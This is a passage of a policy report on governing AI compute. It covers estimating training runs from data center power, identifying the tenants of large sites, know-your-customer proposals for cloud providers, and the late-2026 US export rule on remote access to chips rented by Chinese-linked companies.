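Developers could also make each site less conspicuous by splitting a training run across several campuses. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale, though Data Center Richness describes it as a growing focus for the industry.

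Whoever holds a chip can cut off its user, if necessary by unplugging it. Compute providers have this power over some of the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds on a 2024 proposal to treat cloud companies as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Reselling weakens a provider's control over the final user. If Google resells CoreWeave's capacity to OpenAI, CoreWeave can cut off Google but may not be able to single out OpenAI. A developer with several suppliers also loses only part of its capacity when one of them refuses service.

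Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speeds. This has become harder because a chip's speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it handles. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page for a current Nvidia system, lists 2,500 trillion operations per second per chip with 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Outsiders also struggle to measure finished training runs. For several models, developers published too little for Epoch AI to estimate the training computation directly.

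The supply chain for AI chips was very concentrated in 2024. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only company making a machine that TSMC needed. Ownership of the chips has since become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An agency could cover most of the world's AI chips by questioning these five American companies.

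Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so Nvidia's sales records alone would leave out many chips. Huawei is the hardest of these companies for US officials to oversee, but it is still far behind in the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in China at 7 percent of that of the world's largest data center.

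Concentrated ownership helps only if the owners keep useful records and hand them over. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes existing policies for assuming, rather than demonstrating, that controls on computing hardware are technically feasible.

### From 200 megawatts to a training run

Hut 8's December lease to an unnamed frontier developer covers about 200 megawatts. Hut 8 has not disclosed which chips the site will hold, but anyone can estimate what the tenant could do there with current ones:

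chips = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per chip)

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Suppose the overhead factor is 1.25, each chip needs 2 kilowatts and performs 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilization is 35 percent. The site holds 200,000 ÷ (1.25 × 2) = 80,000 chips, which together do 7 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 1.43 million seconds, or 16.5 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that reached that level.

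The overhead factor is the ratio of utility capacity to IT capacity. The Uptime Institute assumes an average of 1.3 for generative AI, midway between Epoch AI's usual values of 1.2 and 1.4. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites a lower average of 1.14 for specialized AI sites in 2023. Yearly averages tend to be lower than the ratio at peak load, and the peak ratio limits how many chips a site can power.

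SemiAnalysis puts the power per chip at 2.12 kilowatts, including the chip's share of the other server equipment and cooling. The overhead factor already covers cooling, so rounding down to 2 kilowatts is reasonable. Applying Epoch AI's ratios for servers and networking to a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts by itself gives a higher figure of 2.44 kilowatts.

Nvidia advertises a speed of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a system of 72 chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, with 16-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains that the same figure for an earlier system assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Without that shortcut, the chips run at half the advertised speed.

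Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed achieved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but explains that this is harder with larger models because the chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for each other. Developers report widely different results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent on H100 chips, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent on the newer B300 during steady training, and 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts are included.

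The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 16.5 |
| Overhead factor of 1.14 | 87,700 | 15.1 |
| Overhead factor of 1.4 | 71,400 | 18.5 |
| 2.44 kilowatts per chip | 65,600 | 20.2 |
| Utilization of 56 percent | 80,000 | 10.3 |
| Utilization of 18 percent | 80,000 | 32.2 |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 80,000 | 8.3 |

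Utilization and precision affect the estimate much more than the building's efficiency does. The 8-bit case may be the most realistic, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, though utilization might fall at the higher speed. The estimate ranges from just under 5 days with all the fastest values to about 44 with all the slowest.

A developer that could wait 90 days would need only about 37 megawatts in the base case. Epoch AI generally lists US sites only if they will reach roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, so its database could omit a site large enough for this run. These estimates assume that a single run uses the whole site, but operators can divide a data center among many users and jobs.

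### What would each audience do with the name?

Residents need the tenant's name to be made public before the vote, mainly so they can check the company's record in other towns. They also have a financial stake, because most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, according to Epoch AI.

Investors would mainly use the tenant's name to add up how much rent one company owes to several landlords.

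National security officials would check whether a foreign government or a company it controls was using the chips. They could also decide which buildings need protection because valuable models are stored there, and estimate what a rival country could build. For this they need to know the customer's ultimate parent company, but they don't need to publish its name.

AI regulators need to know which developer is training a model, preferably before it is finished. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government can punish a company for skipping required safety measures only if it finds out. If a model causes harm after release, the regulator could also work with the compute provider to shut the model down and identify who deployed it. Police already go to hosting companies when they can't identify the owner of an illegal website. A regulator could keep the developer's name confidential, but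 would need to know when the user changed.

### Aren't most of the users already known?

Few companies can afford a large AI data center, and outsiders know who most of them are. At Epoch AI's usual cost per megawatt, the 200-megawatt site in the example would cost about $6 billion. Epoch AI names a company behind every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024. Sastry and colleagues agree that public information usually gives a rough idea of who has the most computing power, though they consider it insufficient for close oversight.

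But a developer can rent chips instead of buying a data center. The run in the example takes about 32 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $160 million at SemiAnalysis's listed retail price of $5.00 per chip-hour. The price is the same for 80,000 chips over 17 days as for 8,000 chips over five and a half months. The whole project would cost more, because AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Even so, many companies and governments that couldn't pay $6 billion for a site could afford the run.

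The best-known AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, though Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Much of the rest of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses such as recommending videos and placing advertisements, which an AI regulator may not care about. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller chip owners, and their customers are even harder to identify.

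This gap may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, their combined share rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years.

Even at the largest sites, the user may be unknown or may change. Epoch AI projects that a campus owned by the landlord QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will set a record in late 2027 with computing capacity equivalent to 3.5 million H100s, about twice what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists neither a chip owner nor a user for the site. The developer of Grok built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic, so a list of users from 2025 would be out of date.

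### Might the government already know?

The government may already know the name of a tenant the public can't identify, in which case national security officials would learn little if the name were published. The 2023 order also required companies to report the location and size of large computing clusters, and Sastry and colleagues note that governments can use classified methods to look for unreported ones.

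One part of the government may know a tenant's name while another does not, as with Pima County and Tucson over Amazon's project. Officials who know the name may still not know what the tenant is doing. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of new advanced models only when the developer announced them. This is a good reason to doubt that national security requires public disclosure, but the right agency still needs a confidential report.

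### Could disclosure help attackers or rivals?

Sastry and colleagues warn that a leak could show competitors and foreign governments how much they would have to spend to match a model. A central database would be an attractive target for spies, and cloud customers could lose trade secrets if the government monitored their work. The paper also warns that governments could abuse greater control over computing power.

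The risk depends on what the government collects. Anthropic's use of New Carlisle and OpenAI's use of Abilene are already public, so adding them to a register would give an attacker very little. A register that also listed chip counts, training schedules and security arrangements would be far more useful to a spy. The paper recommends exempting small-scale computing and developing ways to check what customers are doing without exposing their data. A regulator could start with the customer's name and ultimate parent company, and ask for technical details only when it had a reason.

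### Does knowing the user reveal the danger?

A company that rents 80,000 chips may be doing something harmless, while a small group with a few chips may be adapting a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialized models can acquire dangerous abilities with relatively little computing. They argue that the amount of computing is only a rough indicator of risk, but a good one for the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator that knew the tenant's name would know which developer to approach, but would still have to test the model.

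A more serious problem is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. At the low end, a developer could match the 80,000-chip run two years later with about 8,900 of the same chips in the same time. At the high end, it would need 22, too few for any plausible system for tracking data centers to detect.

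Sastry and colleagues expected this. They argue that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach over time, but as long as more computing keeps producing better models, the best ones will probably come from a few developers with very large sites. On that view, tracking users gives a government early warning of new abilities but can't stop them from spreading later. *The Closing Window* is more pessimistic and concludes that oversight based on computing power would probably become infeasible if efficiency kept improving.

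*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a developer can make some models more capable by letting them do more computation for each answer. A model trained with a modest amount of computing might then match one trained with much more. The paper notes that many current techniques stop helping after a certain point. If better techniques keep helping beyond that point, a regulator who watches only large training runs could miss a powerful system.

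Developers would still need chips to produce those answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that such heavy use may require access to a cloud company, which could check its customers' identities. These checks would help with a service that answers millions of requests, but much less with someone who runs a single copy of a model on a few machines of their own.

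## What would know-your-customer rules ask of companies that rent out computing power?

A cloud company usually asks a new customer for an email address and a means of payment, and no general US rule makes it check who is behind the account. Banks have had to make such checks for decades under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require them to verify who is opening an account, find out who owns or controls a corporate client, and report suspicious activity. Microsoft and several researchers suggested applying the idea to computing power, and Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the first detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own rule, which focused more on hackers than on large AI developers.

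### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls: in 2023, Chinese companies could still remotely rent the most advanced US chips, which they could not legally buy. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, arguing that a compute provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows how much computing each customer uses, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. They also wanted officials to learn which developers, including American ones, were training the most capable models.

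Their checks would apply only above a threshold, set as a total number of FLOP. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time, a level that would have covered only a handful of models. Officials and industry would review the threshold regularly and could lower it if training became more efficient or raise it if defenses against misuse improved. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP, so they could tell when a customer passed the threshold without looking at the customer's data.

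A provider may not know in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because a customer's total grows as the work goes on. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the provider hasn't completed its checks when the customer reaches 100 percent, it would cut off access. A site with 80,000 current chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 16.5 days, so if that were the threshold, the second warning would come on day 13, a little over three days before the cutoff. Egan and Heim expect providers to face such a short deadline only rarely, because customers negotiate with the provider's sales staff before renting thousands of chips.

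For a customer above the threshold, the provider would have to:

- identify the company, including its directors and board, and check the details against government registers;
- identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent, with their nationality, home address and government identification number;
- ask in general terms what the computing is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets;
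- watch for unexpected changes in use, and keep records of whom it supplied or turned away;
- report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

Some of the suggested signs of high risk are easy to defend, such as being on a US sanctions list, having unclear sources of money, or ordering far more computing power than today's leading models need. Others would flag many harmless customers. For example, a company could attract attention because one of its directors holds a post at a research institute in a "country of concern".

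A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold, receive the reports, investigate suspicious customers and fine providers that ignored the rules. It could also order a provider to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim add that the government could pay rewards to employees who report violations, as it does in banking.

### What banking experience suggests

Egan and Heim took most of these duties from banking, including the 25 percent threshold for ownership. They write that US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

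Customers adapted too. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid a report split their money across several days or accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, called "structuring", a crime. Others used shell companies to hide their identities, which are still a problem for FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules.

This history is good evidence that banks file reports when they fear a penalty, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevent crime, because a rise in reporting shows only that banks are complying. The costs are easier to find. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022.

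The comparison with banking is flawed because cloud companies can see less of what their customers do. A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, but a cloud company can often see only how many chips a customer uses and for how long, not what they are computing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. A customer could claim to be running a finished model while training a new one, and the provider would have to judge from indirect signs, such as how the customer wants the chips connected.

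Banking supervisors also have international support that AI regulators lack. Egan and Heim count 166 national financial intelligence units that share information through one network, and an intergovernmental body sets common standards and lists countries that fall short. But banks have to screen enormous numbers of ordinary customers, while so few organizations rent enough chips to train a frontier model that officials could realistically investigate each one themselves.

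### The rule proposed in January 2024

Two executive orders led to the Commerce Department's proposal. President Trump's order of January 19, 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rent US servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 added duties for foreign resellers and for the training of large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, combined them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

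#### Checking customers

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) contains the text of the rule, which would require every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to write and follow a "customer identification program". Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule would have no minimum size and would apply even to free trials. That makes sense as a measure against hackers, who may need only one cheap server.

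Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons". If they all were, the provider would have to do nothing more. Otherwise it would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and contact information, verify the customer's identity with documents or other evidence, and log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

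"US person" includes any company formed under US law and anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. A foreign company still couldn't avoid the checks just by forming a Delaware subsidiary, because one foreign beneficial owner is enough to bring an account under the rule. But a beneficial owner must be an individual, so if the subsidiary belongs to a foreign corporation with thousands of small shareholders, nobody owns 25 percent. The rule then applies only if an individual abroad exercises "substantial control", a phrase the department left open for comment.

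Each provider would have told the department once a year how many customers it had, how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, and which foreign companies resold its services. Instead of sending the department a list of customers, the provider would have kept their names and given them to investigators on request. It would also have had to keep the records from outsiders, so residents and shareholders could not have seen them.

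#### Resellers and special measures

A foreign reseller is a foreign company that rents US computing power and sells it on. The US provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own identification program. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to send it. If a reseller did not fix a known failure, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. US resellers would count as providers and have the same duties, though they could adopt their supplier's program.

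The rule also allowed "special measures", which let the secretary of commerce forbid or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a record of using US cloud services for attacks, or for customers in a country where many people did so. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary extended it. Both periods appear to start with the secretary's decision, so a measure might bind providers for only about six months. The delay would also give hackers who change servers within days plenty of time to prepare.

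#### Reporting the training of large models

The last main duty concerned large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws or automating parts of an attack. If a provider knew of a deal that could let a foreign person train such a model, it would have to report the deal within 15 days. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owners, and give the training run's expected dates and estimated total FLOP. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft.

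Reports about a foreign reseller's customers would take longer. The reseller would have 15 days to tell the US provider, and the provider would have until day 30 to tell the department. If a customer began training on 80,000 chips as soon as it signed, the department might not learn of a 10^26 FLOP run until two weeks after the run ended.

The duty depended on "knowledge", which the rule defines as export law does. The term covers both being certain of something and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials could infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more, so refusing to ask questions wouldn't remove the duty. A provider that honestly failed to notice seems to have a defense under this definition, though BIS also mentions a provider that "should know" in its discussion of penalties.

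In an analysis published in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought that billing data could reveal a good deal. If a customer has 20,000 connected H100 chips, he wrote, "they're probably not hosting a fashion blog." But he also noted that BIS had not stated which models counted. The text mentions "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model, and leaves the technical conditions to later notices. Without a threshold in FLOP or a similar measure, a provider couldn't tell before a run started whether the run had to be reported.

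The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run that cost $160 million to rent, the penalty could be $320 million. That is a far bigger threat than the one that changed banks' behavior in 1985.

### What applies in December 2026

The Commerce Department seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill also suggests that the rule was never finished, since voluntary reporting would add little if companies already had to report.

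In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports and reseller checks. The identity checks and special measures came from Trump's own 2021 order, so the department might still be able to revive them, but they would not bind anyone until it issued a final rule.

Companies' binding duties come from export law. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)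 says the rule targets remote computing through data centers in third countries. The rule creates a strong reason to find out who rents the chips, but no general duty to identify every customer.

Other export rules also involve some customer checks. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* warns exporters that they must look at who owns and controls a recipient, not just where it is located. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), one condition for certain chip exports to China is that the final recipient uses "rigorous" KYC to keep out unauthorized remote users, so the US government depends on a buyer in China to check who is using the chips.

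A January 2025 rule came closer to covering cloud companies directly. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, BIS told these companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping certain foreign-headquartered companies train advanced models. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the rule, including the category of controlled models on which the warning depended.

Nvidia may now know more about neoclouds' customers than the government does. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips. *Nvidia-Chips nur ohne chinesische Mieter* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a CNBC report that neoclouds get chips only if they rent nothing to Chinese companies. Nvidia has not published the requirements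 and declined to comment on The Information's report.

A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for chips will probably comply with Nvidia's policy faster than with a new regulation. But Nvidia can change the policy whenever it likes, has no duty to pass the names to officials, and has a commercial interest in knowing who its customers' customers are. The policy also can't cover Google's or Amazon's own chips.

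### Three customers

The two proposals would affect a foreign start-up, a US AI developer and an unnamed tenant differently. As of December 2026, none of the three faces a general identity check, though export law or a supplier's own policy may impose other requirements.

| Customer | Egan and Heim's scheme | The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign start-up using a US cloud | Full checks, but only above the FLOP threshold | Identity checks from the first account, plus a report if it trains a covered model |
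| US AI developer renting through a neocloud | Full checks above the threshold | The neocloud confirms that the developer is a US person and can then stop |
| Unnamed tenant leasing a whole building | Probably no checks by the landlord | Probably no checks by the landlord |

The start-up is the kind of customer the Commerce Department had in mind, but small changes could take it outside the rule. If it formed a Delaware company and all its beneficial owners moved to San Francisco, they would all become US persons. It could also try renting from a US cloud company's foreign subsidiary. BIS proposed not to count such a subsidiary as a US provider, so the rule might not cover servers that the subsidiary owned and ran in its own country. If the subsidiary only resold access to its parent's machines, it would probably count as a foreign reseller and have to check the start-up.

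Anthropic, a US developer, has a reported $35 billion deal to rent computing power through Lambda, a neocloud. Under the 2024 proposal, Lambda would have to establish that Anthropic and its beneficial owners were US persons. After that, Anthropic could train a model of any size without a report, unless it resold some of the capacity to a foreign customer or trained a covered model for one. The government would therefore have learned very little about the largest US developers under the proposal. Egan and Heim's scheme would instead require Lambda to make the full checks, because nationality would affect only how risky the customer looked.

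The rules would be hardest to apply to an unnamed tenant that leases a building. Under the 2024 text, an IaaS product provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which the customer can run its own software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes IaaS as remote access to such resources. A landlord that supplies a building with power and cooling provides none of these resources, whatever the size of the deal. The definition includes machines dedicated to a single customer, so a company that rented out one physical server would be covered, while the landlord of a 352-megawatt building would probably not be.

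One of the rule's examples supports this reading. In it, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in a building someone else owns. That company must report the training, while the building's owner has no stated duty. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* suggests that "certain data center operators" might be covered, which is plausible for operators that also supply the computers.

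Who would have to check customers depends on the tenant. At Beacon Point, the duty would begin with Lambda, if the reports about Nvidia, Lambda and Anthropic are right. But a tenant that installs its own chips and trains its own models has no compute provider, so nobody would have to check it under the 2024 proposal, even if it belonged to a foreign company. Hut 8's December tenant, "a Developer of Frontier AI Models", may be in that position.

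Egan and Heim saw this gap. They suggest that developers using their own chips might also have to monitor their work and keep records, but think this would probably require a new order from the president. A landlord could at least report its tenant's name and ultimate parent, which it already has on the lease. This would be a new duty, separate from the rules for cloud services.

### Cost, privacy and lost business

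BIS estimated that its rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on about 25 providers and no US resellers. The high estimate is based on 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS thought most of them would not be affected. Even the high estimate is less than half a percent of what US financial institutions reportedly spend on fighting financial crime.

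A provider's workload depends mostly on how many customers it has. BIS estimated that identifying and verifying each one would take 20 minutes. A cloud company with a million foreign customers would need about 333,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 160 people, unless it automated the process. Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid nearly all of this work. Checking who owns a customer that is about to spend tens of millions of dollars costs almost nothing by comparison.

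Companies also complained that they could not tell what the rule required. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) argued that the definition of IaaS lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the standards for an acceptable identification program were insufficient. The first complaint has some merit, since BIS meant the definition to include services that speed up the delivery of web pages or look up internet addresses. The second conflicts with other companies' requests to BIS in 2021 for flexible rules that let each provider judge its own risks, because such rules always leave some doubt about what is enough to comply.

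Privacy is a more serious problem for the training reports than for the identity checks. A developer already gives its bank most of the information needed to identify its owners. The training report would also include details of training practices and any recent theft of model files. One clause is so unclear that it could require either the type of chip or the type of model. The customer would be giving this information to a cloud company that may be a direct competitor. Fist asks whether a French AI lab would want its US supplier tracking the models it develops, and suggests hardware that can confirm facts about a computation without revealing the code or data. It would be simpler for customers to send the technical details straight to the government, so that the provider reports only who they are and how many chip-hours they used.

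Some companies warned BIS that the rules would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim accept that a US scheme could do this over time if other countries did not adopt similar rules. In the short run, customers that need thousands of advanced chips have few alternatives, since five US companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But a customer that needs one server can leave easily, so the risk of losing business is another argument for a high threshold. Fist adds that banning a customer that can go elsewhere may be worse than keeping and monitoring it.

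### False names, resale and split orders

Customers with something to hide may give a false name. Fist notes that anyone rich enough to pay for a frontier training run can also afford fake documents and shell companies. The 25 percent ownership threshold makes it easier to hide who is in control, because five partners with 20 percent each all fall below it. A provider would then have to find out which of them was in control.

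Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help providers and investigators, but FinCEN has since exempted every company formed in the United States from it. They also argued that officials could investigate customers one by one because so few need this much computing power, and that argument has held up better. A new shell company with no staff, no published research and $100 million to spend on chips would stand out. The checks are more likely to fail when a real business rents chips openly and lets someone else use them.

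Resale causes similar trouble even when everyone is honest. Under the 2024 proposal, each company in a chain would check only the next, so if Google resold CoreWeave's capacity to OpenAI, CoreWeave would not have to learn OpenAI's name. That works as long as every reseller checks its own customers. When resellers are abroad, the US provider would have to supervise companies whose customers it can't see, and its main means of enforcement would be to stop supplying them. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers have that information.

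A customer can also divide its order among several providers and stay below Egan and Heim's threshold with each. This is harder for a large training run, which works best on one tightly connected group of chips, than for experiments or for running many copies of a finished model. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about their customers, and mention a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on what providers may share, as the agencies have already done for information about cyberattacks.

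## How do US export controls reach foreign users who rent chips instead of buying them?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced US chip could often legally rent one in another country. Export controls covered where a chip went and who received it, and a company that rents a chip uses it over a network without receiving it. On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap by requiring suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to ask who a data center's customers are.

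### Why renting did not count as exporting

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. BIS did count shipping a server abroad or letting people abroad download software as an export. But if a foreign customer only used software on a US server, and received no code, license key or controlled technology, the company running the server had exported nothing.

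The opinions became much more important after October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions depend on ownership as well as geography. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for chips meant for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

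A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to buy the chips, but it could still rent them, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. A Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and sell the subsidiary time on them.

### Who rented chips, and how many?

One early example is iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek used cloud companies and other third parties to rent access to Nvidia's A100, a chip it could not easily buy. The report also mentions an accusation that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used intermediaries to buy banned components. BIS's opinions gave a legal argument to companies that rented chips, as iFlytek did, but not to those that took delivery of them.

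By 2026, renting had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. It is hard to say how much they rented, because the best-known estimate covers only chips that ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips there at more than 1.5 gigawatts, well above the roughly 1 gigawatt at New Carlisle, the largest known AI data center. That figure is evidence of smuggling, and capacity rented abroad, in Malaysia for example, would be additional.

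#### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

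The Information, which covered the run-up to the November rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, gives a different figure. It has reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The two sums don't necessarily conflict, because the larger one covers everything Megaspeed agreed to buy from Nvidia. If the China sales are part of that total, more than half of the chips by value were for China in some sense.

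The main difficulty is distinguishing chips sent to China from chips that Chinese customers use remotely. Megaspeed broke the law if it sent a restricted chip to China without a license, but it may have done nothing illegal at the time if it kept the chip in another country and let a Chinese customer use it over the internet. An inspector could count the chips to check whether they were still in the data center, but the count would not show who was using them.

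### What the November rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section to the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese company "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide applications case by case.

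The rule requires a supplier to have a license to export a chip, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, though some accounts say it does, including AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis's work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Wiley concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed its old position without abandoning it.

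The difference matters most for data centers in the United States. BIS writes that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but a chip shipped from a US warehouse to a data center in Virginia never leaves the country. On a natural reading, a Chinese company can still rent that chip without anyone needing a license under the new section.

#### Headquarters and ultimate parent

Whether the controls cover a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on where its engineers work or where its subsidiary is registered. They cover the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company but not the Shanghai office of a French carmaker.

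BIS expects suppliers to look beyond this test. Data centers and chip exporters must thoroughly investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. A Singapore start-up that is 30 percent owned by a Chinese investor is not necessarily covered, but its supplier would have to ask whether the investor's company is really its parent. A developer that truly moved its headquarters out of China and had no parent company there would seem to fall outside the test.

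#### Knowledge and changes of use

As in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter has a defense if it asks careful questions and gets convincing lies, but it may not have one if it never asks.

A supplier also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. Export law normally has a "de minimis" exception for foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use it if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited end use. A foreign-made server containing a covered chip needs the same license as the chip.

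The most far-reaching provision covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Thai company imports 1,000 chips to serve Thai banks, loses the contract and rents the chips to a Chinese AI developer. The change of use counts as a transfer even though the chips haven't moved, and the Thai company needs a license. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

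#### The exemption for recommendations

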